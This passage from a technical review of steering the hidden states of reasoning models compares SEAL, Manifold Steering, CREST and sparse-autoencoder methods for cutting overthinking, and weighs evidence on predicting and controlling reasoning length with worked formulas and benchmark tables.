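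The paper's headline result, the 11-point gain in the first row, shrinks to 1.7 points with sampling because the unsteered model does much better. Greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself, and steering probably helps it stop. Steering reduces token use by a similar amount with either decoding method. The gains on programming problems hold up better with sampling. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 49.7% to 56.3% on LiveCodeBench, even though the vector came from mathematics.

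Reducing reflection alone or transitions alone also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, to 88.6% and 87.8% with greedy decoding. Reducing execution lowered it to 65.0%. Stronger steering removed more reflection and transition steps but didn't always improve accuracy, so some of these steps appear to be useful. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) similarly argues that static steering vectors can lead to underthinking because they push a hidden state away from overthinking without a target to stop at.

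### Penalising the words instead

The obvious alternative to SEAL is a logit penalty, which makes words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely by lowering their scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods. The penalty is typically 3, which divides the odds of choosing a word by about 20.

With sampling, the penalty did nearly as well as steering on MATH-500 for the 7-billion-parameter model, at 90.3% with 2,831 tokens. But the penalty led the model to express reflection and changes of approach in other words more often, while steering reduced these reworded steps. This is good evidence that the vector affects more than the two or three most obvious words.

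The drop in reflection steps is weaker evidence that the vector reduces checking in general. A model can substitute *x* = 3 back into an equation without saying that it is checking, and SEAL's rules would label that step as execution. The vector could therefore make unannounced checks more common while removing announced ones, which would help explain how a model can keep its accuracy with far fewer reflection steps.

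### Removing noise from the direction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, remove part of the hidden state instead of adding a vector:

new state = old state − strength × (old state · *r*) *r*

Here *r* is a vector of length 1 pointing toward overthinking. If *r* is (1, 0) and the strength is 0.3, the state (3, 1) becomes (2.1, 1). As in *ThinkEdit*, the size of the change depends on how far the state lies along *r*. The researchers apply this change at every layer and token.

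The direction *r* is the difference between the average hidden states for two groups of mathematics questions. The groups were selected from 20,000 questions by sampling five responses to each. In one group, all five responses ran past 16,000 tokens and had more than 20 hesitation words. In the other, all five stayed under 1,000 tokens and had no hesitation words.

On MATH-500, increasing the strength of this direction at first shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses. They then stopped shrinking, and above a strength of 1.5 they grew longer again. When asked what power of 4 equals 8, the model wrote a 1 followed by an endless string of zeros.

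Huang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the direction. They applied PCA to the hidden states of both groups and found that the first ten components accounted for over 70% of the variance. Manifold Steering keeps only the part of *r* that lies in the space of the main components:

*r*(new) = *UU*ᵀ*r*, rescaled to length 1,

where the columns of *U* are those components. For example, if the main components were the first two axes, (4, 2, 1) would become (4, 2, 0) before rescaling.

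With the new direction, the 7-billion-parameter model's token use fell from 3,824 to 2,239 on MATH-500 and from 1,143 to 440 on GSM8K. Accuracy barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.4% on MATH-500 and from 87.5% to 87.6% on GSM8K. Token use also fell by 12 to 27% on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The researchers chose the steering strength of 0.3 using MATH-500 itself. A strength of 0.5 cut token use on that benchmark by 77% but lowered accuracy.

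Like the projection, using more examples reduces this kind of noise. According to the researchers' formula, the expected squared length of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of examples. They computed the direction from 100 examples per group although they had 500, so using all of them should have reduced the expected squared length by about 80%.

The contrast has another problem that more examples wouldn't fix. For the overthinking group, the researchers cut each response at the hesitation word "wait" and read the hidden state there. For the concise group, they read the state at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. The two groups therefore always differ in whether the last word is "wait" and in how far the response has got. Projection probably keeps this difference, because it is likely to be one of the largest sources of variation in the combined data. Of all the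 vectors in this section, this one has the strongest built-in link to the word itself.

### Acting on selected attention heads

*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents CREST, a method that edits the output of selected attention heads. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so some may be especially involved in checking earlier steps.

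The researchers split responses to 500 mathematics problems into steps and used keywords to label each step as linear or non-linear. Non-linear steps include checks and changes of approach. For every head, they trained a linear probe to predict the label from the head's output at the end of the step. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and averaged each one's output over the non-linear steps. They then projected these averages onto the main components of the data, much as Manifold Steering does.

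During generation, CREST edits each selected head's output at the end of every step. It removes the part along that head's vector *v* and restores the original length:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*

new output = *x*′ × (length of *x* / length of *x*′)

If *v* is (1, 0), removing the component along *v* changes the output (3, 4) to (0, 4), and restoring the original length gives (0, 5). Because the method always removes the whole component, it has no strength setting to tune. The researchers still had to choose the number of heads, and they settled on about 38% after trying several values on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, which they also use as a test.

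An experiment with an earlier version of the edit supports the choice of heads. Steering the 7% of heads with the best probes changed the number of reasoning steps, while steering the 7% with the worst probes barely did. In one example, the model solved a problem in 17 steps without steering, 12 with non-linear reasoning suppressed, and 45 with it amplified. It reached the same answer each time.

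CREST reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's token use on AIME 2025 from 12,139 to 8,083 without changing its accuracy of 43.3%. The larger, newer Qwen3-30B also kept its accuracy on that test but used only 8.6% fewer tokens. The token savings are more convincing than some of the accuracy gains. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 32.3% to 40.9%, but Lin and colleagues measured 46.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family without steering. The larger model's low starting score suggests a problem with the test setup, which steering may have partly offset.

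The table compares the three methods on the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the same test, MATH-500, using sampling.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 89.7% → 91.3% | 3,334 → 2,695 | 19% |
| Manifold Steering | 88.2% → 88.4% | 3,824 → 2,239 | 41% |
| CREST | 91.6% → 92.4% | 4,020 → 2,661 | 34% |

The unsteered scores differ from one another by more than any of the gains, so the table doesn't show which method is most accurate. Steering with Azizi and colleagues' contrast between verbose and concise solutions saved 61% of the tokens on this model and test, also with almost no change in accuracy. Targeting checks and changes of approach therefore has no clear advantage if the only goal is a shorter response.

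All three methods apply the same rule whether the reasoning is going well or badly. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) instead monitors attention heads and steers them only when their outputs move toward a region associated with errors.

### Which checks would happen again?

SEAL and CREST treat every step with a keyword as an equally good example of a habit. In April 2026, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They collected 541 reflection and transition steps from 100 problems, cut the text just before each one, and let the model continue ten times. The stability score of a step is

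*s* = (continuations with reflection or a transition) / 10.

The behaviour never came back for 292 of the steps (54%). Only 36 steps (6.7%) had a score of 0.8 or more, and the average score was 0.167.

The researchers explain why this matters with a simple model of the hidden state *h* at the start of a step:

*h* = *z* × *d* + context + noise

Here *d* is the direction of the habit, and *z* is 1 if the model is committed to the habit and 0 otherwise. If *z* is 1 with probability *p*, then averaging many states gives the average *p* times *d*, plus any remaining context and noise. The average *p* is about 0.17 across all 541 steps and about 0.9 across only the 36 stable ones, so using the stable steps makes the signal roughly 5.4 times as strong relative to the noise from each step.

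The researchers describe the other 93.3% of steps as unstable, but in 213 of them the behaviour came back in one to seven of the ten continuations. Even a step that scores zero could be a real check that the model made by chance. The score measures how strongly the preceding text leads to a check, which is useful for building a vector but doesn't test whether the keyword labels are correct.

The final method keeps the 36 stable steps and then removes information about the question. The researchers ran the model on each question alone, averaged its hidden states, and found the four main directions in which these averages differ between questions. They then projected those directions out of the steering vector:

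*v*(new) = *v* − *VV*ᵀ*v*,

where the columns of *V* are the four directions. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with two limits on response length.

| Vector | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.2% | 60.8% |
| SEAL | 42.6% | 73.4% |
| Projection only | 44.2% | – |
| Stable steps only | 49.6% | – |
| Stable steps and projection | 50.4% | 78.4% |

Most of the improvement over SEAL comes from selecting stable steps rather than from using fewer steps. Vectors from five random sets of 36 steps averaged 42.5%, about the same as SEAL. All of these steps contain the keywords, so if the vectors encoded only the keywords, the random sets should have worked about as well as the stable ones. The stable steps might still start with "Wait" more often than the others. Matching the sets by opening word would control for this.

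Much of the accuracy gain from steering here probably comes from letting the model finish before the token limits, which are short for it. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model used about 4,000 tokens on average and scored 79.9% with sampling and no steering, which is higher than the best result in the table. The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.8 by comparing scores on MATH-500, which slightly favours their method.

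With the 4,096-token limit, average response length fell from 1,547 words to 1,008. Reflection keywords fell from 39.1 per response to 10.7, which is more than the shorter length alone would explain. SEAL left about as many keywords (10.3) but scored 5 points lower, so the keyword count can't explain the difference in score.

The same vector also raised the accuracy of two related models of the same size, one from 66.2% to 81.6% and the other from 72.6% to 81.2%. Telling the original model to reflect less raised its accuracy only from 60.8% to 67.2%, although the researchers tried few wordings.

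### Finding habits without labels

Keywords and labels can find only habits that someone has already thought of. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for others. This is a small network that learns a dictionary of vectors and approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

state ≈ *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + … + constant

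The *w*'s are the dictionary vectors, and most of the *z*'s are zero for any given state. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the number of nonzero *z*'s. The method, called RISE, learned 2,048 vectors for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from hidden states at the ends of steps in responses to 500 MATH training problems.

Training the dictionary needs no labels, but interpreting its vectors usually does. The researchers had GPT-5 label steps as reflection, backtracking or other, then averaged the dictionary vectors that were most active on reflection alone. On AIME 2025, removing the component along this average at the end of each step reduced the number of reflection steps from 90.5 to as few as 58.6, and amplifying it raised the number to as many as 166.9. The same vector had effects in the same directions on GPQA Diamond.

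They found a second vector without labelling any habit, by searching for a combination of dictionary vectors that minimised entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Steering with this vector reduced reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem. Steps that would have begun with "Wait" or "Alternatively" more often began with numbers.

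These interventions change the hidden state at the last layer. No later layer processes that state, so the change directly affects only the scores for the next token. Later tokens draw on the output of earlier layers, so the change can influence them only through the token the model picks. RISE is therefore closer to a logit penalty than SEAL is, although RISE's penalty depends on the hidden state and covers the whole vocabulary.

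Such an intervention removes over half of the reflection steps, which suggests that the words and the habit aren't fully separate. The model generates the rest of a step from text that includes its opening word. Inserting "Wait", as budget forcing does, can prompt a check, so preventing the word can also prevent the check that would have followed.

Other researchers have also adapted sparse autoencoders to this task. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) limits the dictionary to between 5 and 50 vectors, so that each must represent a broad type of reasoning. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also gives the autoencoder the preceding steps, so that its dictionary represents what each new step adds.

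### Testing for more than vocabulary

Sparse autoencoders may be particularly likely to pick up words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a simplified model in which training penalises the total size of the *z*'s. Suppose a hidden state contains a signal of size 3 for the word "wait", along one dictionary vector. The rest of the reasoning also has size 3 overall, but it is spread over 100 vectors at 0.3 each, because models can express a check in many ways. If the penalty reduces every *z* by 0.5, stopping at zero, the word's signal survives at 2.5 and the rest disappears.

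The researchers then tested real dictionary vectors, or features, from six language models. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. For each feature, they added a few of its most strongly activating words to the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, even though the text still contained no reasoning.

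For features that passed this test, Gemini 3 Pro wrote counterexamples: text without reasoning that was meant to activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that were meant not to. All 248 features tested this way failed. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", regardless of what followed.

Ma and colleagues tested only single features that separate reasoning from other text, so a combination of features, or a difference of means, could still represent a habit such as checking. The same two tests would be easy to apply to a steering vector. A researcher could measure how far hidden states lie along the vector in an ordinary story that contains "Wait" or "let me check", and in a real check that contains none of the usual words. A vector for checking should give high values only for the real check.

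These tests show what a vector detects. To find out what steering with it removes during generation, a researcher could stop the thinking block after a correct intermediate result, change one number in that result, and let the model continue with and without steering. The model should correct the error about as often as before if steering removes only words that announce a check, such as "wait", and less often if it removes the checking itself. Repeating the test with a logit penalty on those words, set to give the same average length, would show whether steering hidden states preserves more of the useful checks than suppressing words does.

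## Predicting reasoning length before the model starts to think

A reasoning model usually writes more about a hard question than an easy one. Some of the extra length comes from problems during reasoning, such as a failed approach, but some may be predictable from the model's hidden states after it reads the question and before it starts reasoning. Researchers could perhaps also change the length by shifting those states. Prediction works well on mathematics problems. Control is less certain, because a direction in the hidden states can predict length or difficulty without the model using it.

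### Reading the length from the question

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes to predict the number of thinking tokens from the hidden state at the start-of-thinking token. At that point the model has processed the whole question but hasn't written anything. The questions came from MATH, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. At each layer, the prediction is

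predicted length = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the hidden state, and *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and intercept. The researchers used Lasso regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to zero, so the probe is less likely to fit noise.

The predictions improved with depth, and their correlation with the actual lengths exceeded 0.8 in later layers. This held for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, which have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and for QwQ-32B. The correlation was 0.84 in one of the distilled models, so the predictions account for about 71% (0.84²) of the variation in length.

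Sheng and colleagues conclude that models plan how much to reason before they start. A simpler explanation is that the hidden state encodes how hard the question looks, and harder questions lead to longer reasoning. A probe that detected only a problem's difficulty level in the MATH dataset, from 1 to 5, might already predict length fairly well. Measuring the correlation within a single level would show how much information about length the hidden state contains beyond that level.

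A problem's difficulty is easy to read from a model's hidden states. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models. The best probes' difficulty rankings had a rank correlation with human results of 0.88 on American mathematics contest problems and 0.81 on programming contest problems.

Length is harder to predict outside mathematics. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict it from the first hidden states of the thinking block on 12 tasks, including logic puzzles and general knowledge. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the tasks. Even with probes more flexible than linear ones, the correlations between predicted and actual length were unstable and often low on most tasks.

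The two exceptions were determining whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list and finding the largest sum obtainable from a list of numbers under certain rules. Reasoning on both tasks grows with the length of the list, so a probe can succeed by reading the length of the input. In a third task, deciding whether two points in a network are connected, the amount of reasoning depends on the path between the points, and the probe predicted it poorly.

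These results suggest that the model roughly estimates length from visible features of the question, rather than from a plan of the steps. Such an estimate can still be useful. Li and colleagues' budget guidance also relies on predicted lengths, although it updates them during reasoning.

### A direction that grows with difficulty

To find a steering vector, Sheng and colleagues took the difference of means between each harder MATH level and level 1, again at the start-of-thinking token:

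*r*(*i*) = average state at level *i* − average state at level 1, for *i* = 2, 3, 4, 5.

At the layer where the four vectors were most closely aligned, their cosine similarities were around 0.99. The vectors for harder levels were also longer, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens each level needed. Harder questions therefore seem to move the average hidden state further along a single line.

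The similarity is high partly because all four vectors subtract the same level 1 average. Even if the averages were unrelated points, equally spread out in many dimensions, the cosine similarity would be about 0.5, though that is still far below 0.99. A stricter test would compare the step from level 2 to level 3 with the step from level 4 to level 5, since these steps have no level in common.

The researchers also applied their length probe to the steering vectors and usually got positive predictions. This adds little evidence that the vectors control length. For a linear probe,

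*w* · *r*(5) = average predicted length at level 5 − average predicted length at level 1.

If the probe predicts longer reasoning for harder questions, the right-hand side has to be positive even if the model doesn't use the direction, so only an intervention can test whether it does.

### Steering with the difference between hard and easy questions

At each layer, Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors, multiplied the average by a strength between −0.2 and 0.2, and added it at every token position. Positive strengths move the state toward harder questions. On mathematics, they generally lengthened the reasoning, while negative strengths shortened it and usually lowered accuracy. The length of the final answer after the thinking block barely changed.

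The vector also worked on science and programming questions, although it came from mathematics. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with average reasoning tokens first and accuracy in brackets. In code execution, the model predicts a given program's output. For code generation, Sheng and colleagues reported only the length because they had trouble extracting the programs for grading.

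| Test | −0.2 | −0.1 | No steering | +0.1 | +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1,022 (5.7%) | 5,251 (22.3%) | 6,998 (33.9%) | 7,876 (40.2%) | 8,380 (40.3%) |
| LiveCodeBench, code execution | 281 (61.9%) | 678 (72.7%) | 1,626 (79.2%) | 2,943 (74.6%) | 4,688 (80.9%) |
| LiveCodeBench, code generation | 1,905 | 8,333 | 8,964 | 9,550 | 10,233 |

The shortest responses on GPQA Diamond were probably broken rather than concise. Their accuracy was 5.7%, while guessing among four options would score 25%, which suggests that many contained no usable answer. A strength of 0.2 is also large, because the program adds the vector at all 28 layers. If these additions simply accumulated, they would total 5.6 times the average difference between harder and easiest questions.

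Moderate steering toward longer reasoning raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of the gain came from AIME 2024. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 5.8 points on AIME but only 0.4 on MATH-500 and 0.8 on OlympiadBench. With 30 AIME problems and eight responses to each, 5.8 points is 14 more correct responses out of 240. All five models improved on AIME, which makes pure luck less likely. But if the researchers picked the best of several steering strengths for each test, the reported gains are somewhat inflated.

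The same 14-billion-parameter model is also an exception to the effect on length. Moving its hidden state toward harder questions at a strength of +0.2 shortened its reasoning from 6,366 to 5,137 tokens on GPQA Diamond and from 7,299 to 6,494 on code generation.

### The end-of-thinking token

Sheng and colleagues propose that the vector works by changing the logit of the end-of-thinking token. Steering toward shorter reasoning raised this logit, and steering toward longer reasoning lowered it. This logit changed much more than the logits of randomly chosen tokens or of the token that ends the whole response.

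Even a small change in this logit can matter, because the model has many chances to stop. If it can end its thinking only at paragraph breaks, and has a 5% chance of doing so at each one, it will write 20 paragraphs on average. Lowering the logit by 0.5 reduces the probability to 3.1%, which raises the average to 32 paragraphs.

The shift matters most at points where stopping is already plausible. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, steered four ordinary language models with vectors for 50 concepts and measured which tokens became more likely. While the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that had already been among the top 2.5%. For one token with probability *p*, a small change in its logit changes its probability by approximately

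*p* × (1 − *p*) × change in logit.

Raising the end-of-thinking logit by 0.5 would increase *p* by about 10 percentage points where *p* is 30%, but by only 0.005 points where *p* is 0.01%, so it would rarely stop the model in the middle of a calculation.

The vector does more than make the model stop sooner. In one of Sheng and colleagues' examples, the 32-billion-parameter model computed 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to −100. Without steering, it opened with "Okay", solved the problem in several ways and used 2,253 tokens. With steering, it opened with "First", grouped the numbers into 50 pairs and reached −50 in one paragraph. If steering had only made the model stop sooner, the two responses would have started the same way.

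Steering may change reasoning length partly by changing the first word, which was also part of the mechanism when Lin and colleagues inserted "To". Steering toward shorter reasoning lowered the score for "Alright", a typical start of very long responses. The score for "Wait" changed by less than one ten-millionth, which is too small to matter. Fixing the first word while steering would show how much of the effect depends on it.

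Sheng and colleagues tested the end-of-thinking logit directly by multiplying it by a constant. Doubling it cut the 7-billion-parameter model's thinking on MATH-500 from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy fell from 92.2% to 56.2%. In the other four models, doubling changed the thinking by less than 4%. Multiplying by 0.8 made all five models think for far too long and solve almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the change in this logit results from planning rather than causing it.

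The test is too crude to establish this. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers a logit of 30 by 6, which divides the token's odds by about 400, but lowers a logit of 1 by only 0.2, so the effect is largest when the model is about to stop. A closer comparison would add to the logit the average change that steering produces in it. If that reproduced steering's effect on length but not on accuracy or style, the change in the end-of-thinking logit would explain when the model stops, and the vector's other effects would explain how it reasons until then.

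### Comparing internal paths of different lengths

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) asked whether hard questions change the path that a model's hidden states follow, beyond making it longer. They tested six reasoning models and matched ordinary chat models on 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which involves deciding whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold.

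The researchers estimated each problem's difficulty from the results of 32 models, using

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(model's ability − problem's difficulty)).

They recorded the hidden state every ten tokens and measured how direct its path was:

directness = distance from first state to last state / total distance travelled.

A straight path has a directness of 1. A path with many turns has a directness near 0.

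Longer paths get lower directness scores even if the model is doing the same thing throughout. Suppose every step has length 1 and goes in a direction unrelated to the others. After *N* steps, the state has travelled a distance of *N* but is only about √*N* from its starting point, so its directness is about 1/√*N*. That is 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400.

Suppose an easy problem takes 100 steps with a directness of 0.10, and a hard one takes 400 steps with a directness of 0.06. The hard problem's path is more direct than we would expect from its length alone, even though its directness is lower, so a comparison that ignores length would get the effect of difficulty backwards.

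Gjølbye and colleagues corrected for this by predicting directness from the logarithm of the number of tokens, separately for each model and layer. They then correlated difficulty with the part of directness that length didn't explain. On the programming problems, the median correlation for reasoning models changed from −0.73 before the correction to +0.41 after it. The corrected median for chat models was −0.04. The difference between the two kinds of model was smaller in mathematics (+0.05 for reasoning models and −0.11 for chat models) and almost absent in satisfiability (+0.26 and +0.24).

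The size of the corrected effect depends on the correction method. A correction based on 1/√*N* ranked the results much like the main correction (correlation 0.96), but comparing responses within groups of similar length gave a correlation of −0.62 with the main ranking. The researchers report that the gap between reasoning and chat models on programming problems remains under all four corrections they tried, though its size varies. The need to account for length is therefore better established than any particular corrected number.

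Steering experiments have the same problem. A vector that shortens reasoning will tend to make the reasoning path more direct simply because the path has fewer steps. To show that the vector also changes how the model reasons, researchers have to compare paths of equal length or correct for the difference.

### Steering and erasing a difficulty direction

Gjølbye and colleagues then tested whether a direction that predicts difficulty also controls the model's reasoning path. They trained linear probes on hidden states from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at many layers and positions, and used the weights of the best probe as the steering direction. They added this direction at one layer during the thinking block, with strengths from −3 to 3 standard deviations of the hidden states along it. For comparison, they also steered with a random direction and with one perpendicular to the probe's.

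The table shows average reasoning length in tokens on the programming problems.

| Direction | Strength −3 | Strength 0 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 39,490 | 39,279 | 39,942 |
| Random | 40,248 | 40,531 | 40,188 |
| At right angles to the probe | 38,197 | 38,894 | 39,632 |

None of the directions changed the length by more than 5% at any of the nine strengths tested. The corrected correlation between difficulty and directness showed no consistent trend either.

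The middle column shows how noisy the test was. Its three values should be equal, because strength 0 means no steering, but they differ by 4%. The three correlations at strength 0 also vary, from 0.32 to 0.53. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect on length, such as the halving that other vectors produce, but it doesn't rule out one of a few per cent.

A second test removed information about difficulty from the recorded hidden states. The researchers trained a probe to predict difficulty, projected its direction out of the states, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until the probes could hardly predict difficulty. On programming problems, three rounds reduced the share of variation in difficulty that a probe could explain from 21.5% to 1.2%, but the correlation between difficulty and corrected directness barely changed, from 0.4829 to 0.4828. On mathematics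 problems, six rounds changed it from 0.1734 to 0.1737.

This shows that the link between difficulty and the shape of the path doesn't lie in the few directions that the probes found. It is weaker evidence about whether the model uses those directions, because the researchers erased them from saved states after the model had generated its response with all the information available. They also removed only three of 3,584 dimensions in the programming case, which would barely change most distances along a path. Erasing the directions during generation would directly test whether the model needs them.

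### Information that can be read and information that the model uses

A probe can find information that doesn't affect the model's output. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state both rise with difficulty, but later layers use only the first to determine when to stop reasoning. A probe could predict difficulty from either number. If it relied on the second, steering along the probe's weights would change its prediction but not when the model stops.

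A probe can even give more weight to the number that differs less between hard and easy questions. Suppose hard questions exceed easy ones by an average of 4 on the first number and 1 on the second. Within each group, the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 16 and 0.25. A standard linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, so its weights are 4/16 = 0.25 and 1/0.25 = 4. It relies mostly on the second number because it is less noisy. The classifier's weights (0.25, 4) point 72 degrees away from the difference of means (4, 1).

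Shafran and Geva found a difference of this kind in real models. They calculated how much a small step along each direction would change the output. The change was 26% larger for differences of means than for probe weights, and 90% larger than for random directions. When they restricted probes to the directions that affect the output most, steering improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while the probes' accuracy at detecting concepts fell by only 3%.

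Several studies of reasoning have found directions that predict well but are ineffective for steering. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a probe that detects whether an error carries through a chain of reasoning, but steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), none of seven ways of choosing a direction for correct answers, including probe weights and the difference of means, consistently changed the success rate, although the tests were small.

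In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters to combine numbers to reach a target and to backtrack from dead ends. Near the end of a response, probes distinguished correct from incorrect attempts with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But no vector consistently improved the reasoning, even when the researchers optimised it to make correct answers more likely, so a difference of means does not guarantee control either.

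Probe weights sometimes work as steering vectors. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predicted the model's likely answer before it began reasoning, and steering along the probes' directions changed the final answer more often than steering along orthogonal directions. The effect was weak in a reasoning model. Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the weights of a difficulty probe, and steering toward "easy" shortened its responses and raised its accuracy on MATH-500. However, the unsteered model often repeated a word until it reached the token limit, so steering may have helped mainly by preventing this repetition.

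### Do the two results conflict?

Sheng and colleagues used a vector based on difficulty to change how long the 7-billion-parameter model reasoned. Gjølbye and colleagues couldn't do so in the same model, but their experiment differed in several ways.

Most importantly, they removed the influence of length before training their probe, by subtracting whatever length could predict from both the hidden states and the difficulty scores. Suppose one number in the hidden state rises with the amount of reasoning a question will need, and another encodes some other sign of difficulty. The correction removes most of the variation in the first number, so the probe has to use the second. Steering along the probe's direction should then have little effect on length. Sheng and colleagues' vector keeps everything that differs between hard and easy questions, including any signal for length. The correction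 is therefore useful for comparing paths, but it doesn't help find a vector that controls their length.

Gjølbye and colleagues probably also weakened their intervention by using probe weights instead of a difference of means, for the reasons above, and by steering only one layer. Sheng and colleagues steered all 28 layers. A shift of three standard deviations can also be small if the hidden states hardly vary along the chosen direction.

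The subject matter is a less likely explanation. Sheng and colleagues derived their vector from mathematics, but it also changed the length of this model's reasoning on programming problems, from 1,905 tokens at a strength of −0.2 to 10,233 at +0.2. The length rose at every step, though most of the difference comes from the strongest steering toward short reasoning.

Token limits may have hidden an effect of steering. Gjølbye and colleagues state a maximum of 32,768 tokens, but the steered responses averaged 38,000 to 41,000, so the steering test must have used a higher limit or a different unit. If most responses reached a limit, steering couldn't have lengthened them, and a modest reduction in reasoning length might not have shown up either. If the numbers are characters rather than tokens, they correspond to roughly 10,000 tokens, which is closer to what Sheng and colleagues measured for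 the same model on code generation.

The two results are therefore compatible. One direction that predicts difficulty after correcting for length doesn't control length, while a broader difference between hard and easy questions does in most of the models tested. An experiment could test which change matters most by steering models on the same programming problems with a difference of means and a probe direction, each with and without the length correction, at the same layers and steering strength.

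Even steering along a direction that represents difficulty may not lengthen reasoning. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) strengthened attention heads that respond to hard problems in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and weakened those that respond to easy ones. A probe then rated the questions as harder, but the model wrote less. On the easiest group, its responses fell from 809 tokens to 692. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model gives up early on problems that seem too hard. A similar change made a Llama model write 267 more tokens on average. Anyone who builds a length control from question difficulty would have to check whether it lengthens or shortens each model's responses.

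## Changing the speed of reasoning as the difficulty changes

Most steering methods so far keep the same strength from the first token to the last. But a single response usually mixes routine arithmetic with a few choices that determine whether the answer is right, so a constant strength may make the model reason too quickly in some parts and too slowly in others. Adaptive control varies the steering while the model reasons. It needs a numerical estimate of difficulty, computed during the response, and a rule for adjusting the steering based on that estimate.

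### Disagreement between layers

Lin and colleagues estimate difficulty from how much the model's prediction of the next token changes across its layers. At every token, they use the logit lens to read a prediction from several early layers and compare each one with the last layer's prediction. They expect a large change when the model is processing something complex, because later layers process most of the meaning.

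The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions *P* and *Q* are:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*) / 2.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Suppose the last layer gives "Wait" a probability of 80% and "So" 20%. If an early layer gives them 70% and 30%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.007. If the early layer gives them 10% and 90%, it is 0.28. The difficulty estimate is the average of this divergence over the chosen early layers.

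For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, these are layers 1 to 14 of 28, and for the two 32-billion-parameter models, layers 22 to 42 of 64. The researchers skip every other layer to save time. They say the method adds no overhead, but scoring the whole vocabulary from about seven extra layers at every token takes some computation.

In mathematical reasoning, the tokens with the highest divergence included "Wait" and "Alternatively", calculation words such as "equals" and "multiply", and words such as "need" and "analysis". Divergence often rose where the model began to analyse the problem, recall a fact or calculate.

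### The sliding-window rule

The rule compares each token's estimate with the previous eight. The threshold is

mean of the eight values + λ × their standard deviation,

where λ is 2 for the two smaller models and 1.5 for the two larger ones. If the new value exceeds the threshold, the program sets the steering to strength 4 toward slow reasoning. Otherwise, it moves the strength by 2 toward fast reasoning, up to a maximum of 4. The new strength applies from the next token on.

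Suppose the model is at full speed and the last eight values were 0.12, 0.08, 0.08, 0.12, 0.08, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.08. Their mean is 0.10 and their standard deviation is 0.02, so the threshold with λ = 2 is 0.14. The model then reaches a difficult passage.

| Token | Estimate | Threshold | Strength for the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 4 toward slow |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 2 toward slow |
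| 11 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 2 toward fast |
| 13 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 4 toward fast |

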